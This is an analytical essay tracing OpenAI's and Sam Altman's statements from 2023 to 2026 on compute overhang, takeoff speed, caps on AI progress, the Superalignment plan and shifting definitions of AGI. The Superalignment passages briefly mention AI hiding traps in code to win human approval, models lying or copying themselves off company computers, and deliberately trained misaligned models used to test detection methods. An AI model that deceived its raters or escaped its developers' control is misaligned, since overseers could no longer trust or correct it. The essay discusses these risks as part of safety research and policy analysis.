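In OpenAI's defence, rivals that produced comparable models within months must have been working on them already, so a race was probably coming anyway. OpenAI also said it spent eight months testing GPT-4 before releasing it partly because of the danger of a race. When Fridman asked Altman in March 2024 whether he felt the pressure of an arms race, Altman answered "Definitely in some ways", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*.

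### Seven trillion dollars, and then Stargate

In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand global chip-making capacity. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips* quotes the opening of the article. Several people told the newspaper that the project would cost several trillion dollars, but only one gave the famous $5 trillion to $7 trillion figure. Daniel (2024) calculated in Fortune that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

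The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the next day with *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, published in Obsolete. He didn't believe Altman would raise the money, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. A year earlier, Altman had cited the danger of a compute overhang as a reason to build AGI sooner, but now he apparently wanted to make as much computing power as possible. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be great to hear about it.

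If the chip factories were built and nothing else about OpenAI changed, AGI would arrive no later than before, and whoever built it would have more hardware to scale it up with. That seems likely to make takeoff faster, and perhaps to shorten the timeline too. Alexander wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument were "feeling betrayed right now". Another critic, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, wrote that you can't multiply investment in hardware and also appeal to the risk of an overhang: "Or, well, you can, but we won't believe you."

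In March Altman told Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion. He said he had joked about making it $8 trillion only after the misinformation was circulating. But he also said "we should be investing heavily to make a lot more compute".

In January 2025 OpenAI publicly announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX that intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. By November Altman was putting OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Unlike the 2024 project, which was about making chips, Stargate was a plan to buy and house them, but orders on that scale also give manufacturers a reason to expand. Stargate is firmer evidence than the anonymously sourced $7 trillion figure that OpenAI was not trying to keep computing power scarce.

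The best way to reconcile the chip plans with the overhang argument is to say that an overhang consists of chips nobody is using for AI, and AI companies put their chips to work as soon as they get them. If hardware and methods improve together, developers see what each increase in scale does before the next one arrives. Chip factories also take years to build, so even a huge programme would produce a steep climb rather than an overnight jump. This defence is fair but incomplete, because chips already in use can later run a better system. If somebody finds a much more efficient method, every data centre running the old one becomes an overhang, unless its chips are too specialised for the new method.

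Altman himself talked about access to computing power. If it is cheap, he told Fridman, he'll have AI read his email all day as well as try to cure cancer, and if it is expensive, he might use it only for cancer. He expected demand to keep growing as the price fell, unlike demand for phones, since most people want only one. This is a good argument for building more chips, but it has no bearing on how fast takeoff would be, and chips built to read everybody's email could be redirected during a takeoff.

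The other common defence is that rivals would build the chips anyway. Alexander partly agreed. Without the $7 trillion, he expected the supply to grow piecemeal over decades through ordinary capitalism, and he preferred that because it left more time to prepare. How much OpenAI added therefore depends on how fast others would have built. But if rivals would build as quickly as OpenAI, a shortage of chips would not have slowed takeoff for long, and OpenAI loses its main reason for expecting an early AGI to make takeoff slow.

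### The argument after 2023

In the same March 2024 interview, Altman still preferred short timelines and a slow takeoff, calling the combination "the safest quadrant and the one I'd most like us to be in". He added that he wanted to make sure of the slow takeoff. He didn't mention an overhang, but he was giving a short answer to a question about competition, so it isn't clear whether he had dropped the argument or just left it out. OpenAI has kept the 2023 post online, but a company that took the argument seriously would have needed to explain, before Stargate, how the project fit with it.

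The argument is also hard to reconcile with limits on AI development, which the 2023 post had suggested. If developers agree to use less computing power for training while factories keep producing chips, unused capacity builds up until the agreement ends. Stein-Perlman calls a cap on training the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang, and prefers a ceiling that rises gradually to one that expires. In September 2026 Pachocki opposed scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By the 2023 post's reasoning, such a slowdown would be safe only if chip production slowed too.

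## The superintelligence posts of May and July 2023: a cap on yearly progress and a four-year safety plan

In February 2023 Altman suggested that leading developers might one day agree to slow the growth of their computing power. On 22 May he, Brockman and Sutskever went further and proposed a limit on how much AI itself could improve in a year. Their short post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), was about systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". In July, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a plan to work out within four years how to control such systems.

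### The May proposals

The three founders thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This is a weak forecast, since someone who gave it a 5% chance could also call it conceivable. It is also a fairly modest picture of superintelligence. Even Walmart employs only about two million people, so matching its output falls far short of outthinking all humans combined. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out that the founders never defined superintelligence precisely.

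They wanted the leading developers to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Governments could set up a joint project for many of the existing efforts to join, or developers could agree to limit growth in the capability of the most advanced models to "a certain rate per year", which they didn't specify.

They also thought the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deploys a model. Companies could start by voluntarily doing what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then make those measures law. Projects well below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on existential risk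 and leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country.

### Three kinds of limit

A cap on yearly progress works differently from a cap on computing power or on capability. Suppose developers measure capability by the longest task an AI can finish, in hours of human work, and it starts at one hour. Each year, extra computing power doubles that length and better methods double it again, so it grows fourfold. In the third year, somebody finds a method that multiplies it by sixteen instead of two.

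| Limit | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 16 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| No growth in training compute | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Ceiling of 16 hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| At most a doubling each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

For two years, freezing computing power has the same effect as the yearly cap. Then the new method arrives, and the freeze does not stop it. The ceiling allows AI to reach 16 hours quickly, then holds it there until somebody raises the ceiling. Under the yearly cap, AI eventually passes 16 hours and every other level, but people get a full year to adjust to each doubling. The cap therefore limits takeoff speed, and it would matter most in the final stages, which OpenAI expected to go quickly.

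The drawback is that capability is hard to measure. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay calling for limits on AI, gives an example of fixed caps on computation, with 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Inspectors can estimate such figures from chips and electricity bills. But capability has no agreed unit, and developers don't know exactly how capable a model is until they have trained it. They would have to predict its abilities well or be willing to shelve it if it exceeded the cap.

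This was still a problem in late 2026, when Pachocki suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models that anyone can download and found that their capability at a fixed perplexity had still grown about half as fast as that of the best such models. If the same holds for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov thought far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

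### Why not stop?

The founders wrote that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They cited its benefits, as Altman had in February, and added that it gets cheaper to build every year, that more and more groups are trying to build it, and that it lies on the path technology is already taking. They said preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

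But falling costs and a growing number of developers would also make a yearly cap hard to enforce. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make their agency workable, yet as superintelligence got cheaper to build, the agency would have to find smaller and smaller projects. Companies would have less reason to cheat on a cap than on a ban, because a cap would still let them make progress. The founders didn't make that argument, and it would probably hold only while a few large companies were far ahead of the rest.

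No agreed cap followed. In May 2024, according to Business Insider, Altman still favoured an international agency to ensure safety testing, but he was wary of lawmakers who might not understand the technology. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including some senior executives, were asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That November, Altman and Brockman again proposed limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, this time on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

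### The Superalignment plan

The founders' third request in May was for the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe. Sutskever and Leike addressed this on 5 July in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade", and that it could lead to human extinction. OpenAI had no way to control such a system. They gave a new team, which they would co-lead, four years to solve the core technical problems.

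"This decade" is about three years earlier than the ten-year horizon in the May post. Both describe what could happen, so they don't conflict, and neither gives a most likely date. In a footnote, Sutskever and Leike wrote that they were very unsure how fast AI would develop over the next few years, so they had aimed at superintelligence, a harder target than AGI. Leike told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the team didn't know how much time it had and wanted a deadline that was ambitious but that it could still meet.

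In 2023 OpenAI aligned ChatGPT largely by having people rate its answers and training it to produce the kind they preferred. This works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who can't follow a million-line program can't tell whether it contains a trap, and may end up rewarding an AI for hiding the trap well.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, and run it on a huge number of chips. People would train it with the help of other AIs. For example, one AI might write a program and another might point out a possible bug. Checking a reported bug is much easier than finding one, so this help lets people judge work that would otherwise be too hard for them to judge. The team would then search the system's behaviour and inner workings for signs of deception. It would test its methods by deliberately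 training some misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, which he thought did nothing to make the hard parts of the problem easier. Filan (2023), interviewing Leike in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, raised a more specific objection. He said that a useful automated researcher has to be creative, good at planning and expert in how AIs go wrong, and that such a system may already be dangerous. Leike answered that nobody knows in which order AIs will acquire these skills. He said OpenAI could measure how good a model was at lying, or at copying itself off the company's computers, and compare that with how useful it was for research. He also thought that people could give the automated researcher small, separate tasks, so that it wouldn't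 need long-term goals of its own.

### Why the plan needs time

Leike told Filan that the first automated researcher would work out how to align the next, more capable version of itself, not a superintelligence. That version would then do the same for the one after it.

Suppose each version needs two months to work out how to align its successor. If OpenAI finishes a new version every six months, that work is done well before the successor is ready. If a new version is ready every two weeks, OpenAI has to leave it switched off for about six weeks or run it without knowing how to align it. OpenAI faces the same choice with every later version, and its rivals may not wait. A yearly cap like the one the founders proposed in May would have left enough time for the plan to work.

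Even so, Leike thought a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely." He compared it to how AIs learning to play Go and the video games Dota and StarCraft got much better from week to week. He thought alignment could keep up for two reasons. Large training runs take months, and the current version can keep working on alignment during that time. Automated researchers could also do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

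The first reason is weaker, because the game-playing systems he mentioned improved during training, without waiting for a new model. The second depends on automating almost all of the work. If people still do 10% of it, output rises at most tenfold, and a thousandfold increase requires AI to do 99.9%. Nobody could check that much research by hand, so people would need good reason to trust the first automated researcher before putting it to work. The plan might therefore work even if progress is fast later, but early progress has to be slow.

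Leike also argued that automation would help alignment more than it helped the rest of AI research, because fewer people work on alignment. If 1,000 people work on making AI more capable and 100 on aligning it, and each group gains 10,000 automated researchers, the first group becomes 11 times as large and the second 101 times as large. But automated researchers run on chips, so the argument fails if the company gives most of its chips to the first group.

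### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Wiblin that this meant 20% of the chips OpenAI had or had ordered, and that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team".

OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power, which would become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. If it had 100 units in 2023 and doubled its supply every year, it would have 1,600 by 2027, and the promised 20 units would be 1.25% of the total.

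The team apparently never got close even to the fixed amount. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI could have given the chips to other people working on the same problem, and the four years don't end until July 2027. But OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet", and it is hard to see why a company that meant this would keep refusing the team chips.

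### The end of the team

Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. He left in May 2024, confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", as Hetzner (2024) reported. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members.

Leike was much less confident. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He thought OpenAI should spend far more effort preparing for the next generations of models, and Silicon Republic quotes his worry that "we aren't on a trajectory to get there". His team had at times struggled to get enough computing power.

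Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They were willing to delay releases until models met their safety standard. They also put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about later ones. That was a change of plan, since Leike had described his team's subject as "a problem that we don't have yet". OpenAI said it had moved the team's remaining researchers into its wider research arm, according to Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

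The promise about computing power changed as well. When US senators asked that summer, in Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), whether OpenAI would honour it, Altman wrote that "as we said last july" the company would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reproduces his post. But in July 2023 OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had described this as additional to its work on making ChatGPT safer. Altman's version may involve more chips, because it isn't limited to those OpenAI had secured by 2023, but the company could keep this version of the promise without doing any research on superintelligence.

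OpenAI kept pursuing an automated researcher after the team ended. In September 2026 it said it had built a research "intern" and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Leike had wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. The newer project is meant to advance deep learning as well as alignment, and so to speed up the progress that alignment has to keep pace with. That same month, with ten months left of the original four years, Pachocki came out against scaling at full speed, on the grounds that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

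### A goal already in public view

OpenAI's official goal was AGI, and Kahn described superintelligence in 2024 as lying beyond it, but the company's leaders had already written openly about building superintelligence. In February 2023 Altman called the transition to a world with superintelligence perhaps "the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". In May the three founders gave their reasons for "building this technology at all" in a post about superintelligence. The Decoder concluded at the time that superintelligence was what OpenAI really wanted.

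Superintelligence was already a goal for OpenAI when Altman said in January 2025 that the company was turning to it. In 2023, though, he and his colleagues had mostly discussed it as something the world had to prepare for, with an inspection agency, a cap on yearly progress and a way to control it. By 2025 OpenAI had none of the three.

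## From September 2024 to March 2025: knowing how to build AGI, aiming at superintelligence, and a fast takeoff "more plausible"

On 23 September 2024, four months after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer, but he was "confident we'll get there".

Counting in days makes the date sound close. Starting from the day of the essay, it works out like this:

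| Days | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 20 June 2027 |
| 2,000 | 5.5 | 16 March 2030 |
| 3,000 | 8.2 | 10 December 2032 |
| 5,000 | 13.7 | 2 June 2038 |

"A few thousand" means more than one thousand, so the first row is too early. The table includes it because VentureBeat calculated that a thousand days is about 2.7 years, and contrasted this with the five years that it said most experts expected. Two thousand days is already more than five years. If "a few" means two to five, Altman thought superintelligence might arrive between 2030 and 2038.

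This is close to what OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023, when they called superintelligence conceivable within ten years and said it could arrive that decade. Altman's "possible" is no stronger a claim than "conceivable", but he sounded surer that superintelligence would come eventually. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quoted his line "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems", and objected that AI still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a lot to run. The remaining problems presumably include alignment too.

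It also isn't clear how capable the AI in this forecast would be. Morris took Altman to mean AI smarter than humans (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, 2024), while VentureBeat used an older OpenAI phrase, "vastly smarter than humans". AI could become smarter than humans years before it becomes vastly smarter.

### What "know how to build AGI" means

Altman published *Reflections* on his blog on 5 January 2025. Most of it is about ChatGPT's growth and the weekend in 2023 when the board fired him. Near the end, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

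Knowing how to build AGI doesn't mean being able to build it quickly or cheaply. Altman didn't say in the post what building it would cost, and he gave no date, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. But in a Bloomberg interview shortly before, which prompted the post according to Fast Company Middle East, he said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

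He also didn't explain his confidence, though the opening of the post suggests a reason. He wrote that OpenAI had moved on to "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning". Fast Company Middle East takes this to mean o1 and o3. Earlier models got most of their ability from the data and computing power used to train them. The new ones also use a lot of computing power while they work on an answer, so OpenAI had a second way to get better results from more computing power. That is a good reason to expect more progress, but it doesn't show that the progress will lead to AGI.

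The words "as we have traditionally understood it" are harder to interpret. TIME explained them with the charter's definition and VentureBeat with the 2023 definition, "generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition covers physical work, but OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team in 2021 and was only then returning to the field, according to VIVE's *OpenAI AMA* (2025). Altman is therefore unlikely to have meant that the company knew how to automate physical jobs such as plumbing. The 2023 definition makes his claim easier to believe but harder to test.

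Altman repeated that the best way to make AI systems safe was to release them gradually and learn from experience. He did not claim to know how to make AGI safe, and he admitted that there was "still so much we don't know".

*Reflections* contains one forecast for a specific year. Altman thought that the first AI agents may start working for companies during 2025 and make a material difference to what those companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, with little help. "May" and "first" make the forecast cautious, since a few useful agents at a few firms would satisfy the first half. The second half is harder to satisfy, because a material change ought to be visible in the firms' output.

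He then wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". The company's leaders had already written about building superintelligence in 2023, but Altman now treated AGI as more or less solved in principle and superintelligence as the work ahead. He described it almost entirely by its benefits, such as faster science and greater abundance. He asked for "great care", but did not mention extinction, an inspection agency or a cap on yearly progress. This was an anniversary post, so these omissions are weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

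### Did AGI come nearer, or did the bar come down?

OpenAI defined AGI fairly consistently in its early years. When the company set up its for-profit arm in 2019, Brockman and Sutskever repeated the charter's definition almost word for word in *The OpenAI Mission*. The wording later became looser. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered a new description. A month later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave another.

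| Date | Source | What AGI is |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| 2019 | Brockman and Sutskever | "Automated systems" that do the same |
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | AI systems "generally smarter than humans" |
| February 2025 | *Three Observations* | A system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields" |
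| March 2025 | *How we think about safety and alignment* | "Just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness" |

The February 2025 definition of AGI is easier to meet than the earlier ones. It replaces "outperform" with "at human level" and "most" work with "many fields", and it drops the autonomy requirement.

In the same essay, Altman imagined a software agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, wouldn't have the biggest new ideas, and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He didn't call this agent AGI. But if OpenAI built it, along with similar agents for law, accounting and chemistry, together they would arguably meet the February 2025 description. They would fail the charter's test, because they need supervision and don't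 outperform people. They would probably fail the 2023 test as well, because agents working at a junior level aren't generally smarter than the people checking their work.

So the definition of AGI did become easier to meet. AI had also improved a great deal since 2023, and AGI was probably nearer on any of these definitions. We can't tell how much of Altman's new confidence came from the looser definition and how much from the progress, because he never made two forecasts, some years apart, using the same definition. He was still loosening the term when he made his most definite forecast, that AGI would come by early 2029.

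His remarks about what AGI would change also point to a lower bar. When the psychologist Adam Grant asked him on a podcast for an unpopular opinion about AI, Altman answered that OpenAI could launch the first AGI "and no one cares that much", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Genuinely Believes OpenAI Will Launch the First AGI*. He thought that twenty minutes later people would be wondering what to have for dinner, though in the long term "everything changes". People might react that way to a good junior programmer that needs supervision, but it is hard to imagine them being so indifferent to machines that do most jobs better than people, even if firms took years to adopt them.

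Later in 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term". OpenAI kept using the term, partly because it mattered in the company's contract with Microsoft, and the plan Altman and Pachocki published in 2026 was still about AGI. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* explained AGI in the plan as AI that can do most cognitive tasks humans can, though the definition may be NDTV's own.

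Lowering the bar for AGI also makes takeoff longer. Suppose AI reaches human level in many fields in 2027, outperforms people at most work in 2029 and becomes superintelligent in 2031. Takeoff lasts four years if measured from the February 2025 description of AGI, and two if measured from the charter's. If nothing else had changed, Altman's looser use of the word should have made him expect a slower takeoff, but he began to think a fast one more likely.

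### "More possible" than two years before

On the podcast with Grant, which Dyos (2025) dates to 6 January, the day after *Reflections*, Altman said that a fast takeoff was more possible than he had thought a couple of years earlier. He said it was hard to reason about how fast it would be, but he had in mind a small number of years rather than a decade.

In March 2023 he had predicted a "very slow takeoff", so his view of how fast things would move after AGI had changed. But he gave Grant no odds, so he may still have thought a fast takeoff unlikely. Someone who raises their estimate from 5% to 10% also thinks it more possible than before.

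Part of the change may also be that Altman now counted as fast some takeoffs he would once have called moderate. On the grid he had described to Fridman, a fast takeoff lasted one year and a slow one five or ten, so three or four years falls in between. Even so, he had stopped telling interviewers to expect a slow takeoff.

The forecast also fits oddly with his joke about dinner, in which nobody cares on the evening AGI arrives. If superintelligence follows within a few years, so does the "long term" in which everything changes.

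Two weeks later, Altman tried to calm speculation that OpenAI had already achieved AGI. Some of the company's admirers had inferred this from its employees' teasers about new models. Fortune (2025) reported that he asked them to lower their expectations "100x". He said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month. His tone had changed, but this didn't contradict *Reflections*, where he had claimed only to know how to build AGI. That claim was part of the reason he now had to lower expectations.

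On 31 January Altman and five colleagues answered questions on Reddit. When asked about recursive self-improvement, Altman replied that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than i thought a couple of years ago", and that it was "probably time to write something about this". McKay, in *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*, called this a notable shift from Altman's earlier, more measured view. VIVE went further and suggested that OpenAI's internal research might be pointing to exponential self-improvement. That is possible, but Altman's reply contains no evidence for it.

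In 2023, Altman had mainly discussed takeoff speed in terms of computing power, not self-improvement. *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement* quotes a passage from Nate Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge* in which Altman calls self-improving AI "really scary" and says OpenAI isn't pursuing it. By January 2025 he was willing to discuss it publicly as a reason to expect a fast takeoff, and by 2026 OpenAI was openly working towards an automated researcher. If OpenAI really had no such plans when Silver interviewed him, its intentions changed as well as its expectations.

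### Three regularities and the takeoff they imply

*Three Observations* came out nine days after the Reddit session. Altman mentions neither takeoff nor self-improvement in it, so it doesn't seem to be the piece he had said it was time to write. But he describes three regularities in the economics of AI, and one can work out roughly what kind of takeoff they would produce.

The first is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources he meant were mainly data and the computing power for training and running the model. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 units of resources to 100 adds as much intelligence as going from 100 to 1,000.

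This idea comes from scaling laws, which researchers fit to the results of training models of different sizes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scale* gives a standard form of the law for computing power:

L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the computing power used in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scale* (2025) puts typical values of α at about 0.05 to 0.08. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. If α is 0.08, halving the loss takes about 6,000 times as much.

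Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L ≈ α log C₀ − α log C, so every tenfold increase in computing power lowers log L by the same amount. Altman's first observation follows if intelligence is measured as −log L. But that measure is a choice of units, and nobody has shown that equal steps on this scale are equal steps in the ability to do research or run a company.

Altman's second regularity is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He compared this with Moore's law, under which the power of computer chips doubles every 18 months. Over three years, Moore's law gives a fourfold improvement and his rule gives a thousandfold one. As an example, he said the price of using OpenAI's models fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen only about 20- to 30-fold. An earlier example of his showed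 a slower decline. The Decoder reported that he had said on Bill Gates's podcast that OpenAI had cut the cost of GPT-3 by a factor of 40, and GPT-3 was more than three years old by then.

The third regularity is that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". Without it, the first would be bad news for investors, since each further step costs ten times as much as the last. If each step also multiplied the value by ten, investors would get the same return on every dollar however much they spent. Altman thinks the multiplier itself grows. In this invented example it doubles at each step, from 20 to 40 to 80:

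| Resources | Intelligence | Value | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8,000 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 640,000 | 64 |

If value really grows like this, spending ten times more each time makes sense, and Altman concluded that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". But he gave no figures for this regularity, the one that would matter most to somebody deciding whether to fund a data centre.

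If the cost of training fell as quickly as the cost of use, which Altman did not claim, a company with a fixed budget would get ten times the effective resources every year, and its models would gain one step of intelligence. If it also tripled its budget every year, its resources would grow thirtyfold and its models would gain about one and a half steps. In both cases, the yearly gain would stay constant. If superintelligence is six steps beyond AGI, takeoff would last six years on the fixed budget and about four on the growing one. Four years would arguably count as the "small number of years" that Altman mentioned to Grant, and reaching superintelligence in that time would not require any AI to improve itself.

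The economy could change faster than this steady climb suggests, because each step is worth more than the last and copies get cheaper. Altman asked readers to imagine 1,000 of the junior software agents he described, or a million. At his rate of price decline, the money that buys 1,000 agents would buy a million three years later.

The same arithmetic may explain the essay's statement that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. A tenfold price cut every year for ten years would make thinking ten billion times cheaper, and the world has about eight billion people. If an AI that did one person's thinking had been affordable in 2025, the same money in 2035 would buy the thinking of more people than were alive in 2025. This works only if the trend lasts the full ten years.

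Altman still told readers that the world "will not change all at once; it never does", and that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. That is consistent with growth like this, which looks unremarkable after one year but enormous after ten.

### How a takeoff can be continuous and fast

In March 2025 OpenAI made its gradual view of AGI development official. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment", when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one in a series of steadily more useful systems.

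Altman had told Forbes much the same in February 2023, but the company was now using this view to judge its past caution. OpenAI wrote that if AGI comes in one leap, the only way to prepare is to practise for that moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as it did when it held back GPT-2. If progress is continuous, it said, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

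OpenAI seems to have toned down this passage after publishing it. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version that says the older view leads to caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI's page now calls the caution "outsized" and presents it as a source of safety lessons. Brundage, who disputed this history of GPT-2, also worried about the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post made OpenAI more inclined to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

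"Continuous" describes the size of the steps between one system and the next, while "fast" describes how long the whole series takes. In another version of the example with six steps from AGI to superintelligence, the first step takes a year, and each later step takes three-quarters as long as the one before because AI helps with the research.

| Step | Months it takes | Months since AGI |
|---|---|---|
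| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 39.5 |

Here, each system is only one step better than the last, as OpenAI described, yet superintelligence arrives in a little over three years. OpenAI's March statement is therefore compatible with what Altman told Grant and the Reddit users, though it sounds more reassuring. But OpenAI also expected AGI to start transforming the world "within a few years", and thought the world afterwards would probably differ more from today's than today's differs from the world of the 1500s.

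As with the Superalignment plan, though, small steps help little if they come too quickly. If OpenAI needs six months to test a system, release it and learn from its use, it has time to do so during the first three steps in the table but not during the last three. Even with enough time, the lessons may not apply to later models. OpenAI conceded that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

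The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares ran when he commented on Altman's 2023 draft, objected to the whole approach. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that OpenAI had named human extinction as a possibility in some earlier posts but now wrote only of an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". OpenAI had treated uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn on the way, but MIRI argued that if there is a decent chance of extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait until somebody knows how to avoid it. Continuous progress doesn't settle this dispute, because a series of small steps can still end in a system that nobody can control.

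In March 2025 OpenAI said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had made while keeping the AI itself private. This is more specific than the 2023 promise to reconsider "continuous deployment". But OpenAI did not repeat Altman's 2023 view that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. Limiting who can use a model does not lengthen the last few steps in the table if the laboratory is already using the AI that speeds them up.

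## The June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity": a takeoff that has started and feels manageable

In January 2025, Altman said on Reddit that it was probably time to write something about the chance of a fast takeoff. On 10 June he published *The Gentle Singularity* on his personal blog. He didn't say whether this was the piece he had in mind, but its first sentence is about takeoff: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He went on to say that humanity was close to building superintelligence, and that so far it was much less weird than one would expect.

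Strictly speaking, a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that people now use the word for any rapid takeoff, even if nothing becomes infinite. Altman used it even more loosely, for a process in which "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" (the minimum people expect).

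### What Altman claimed

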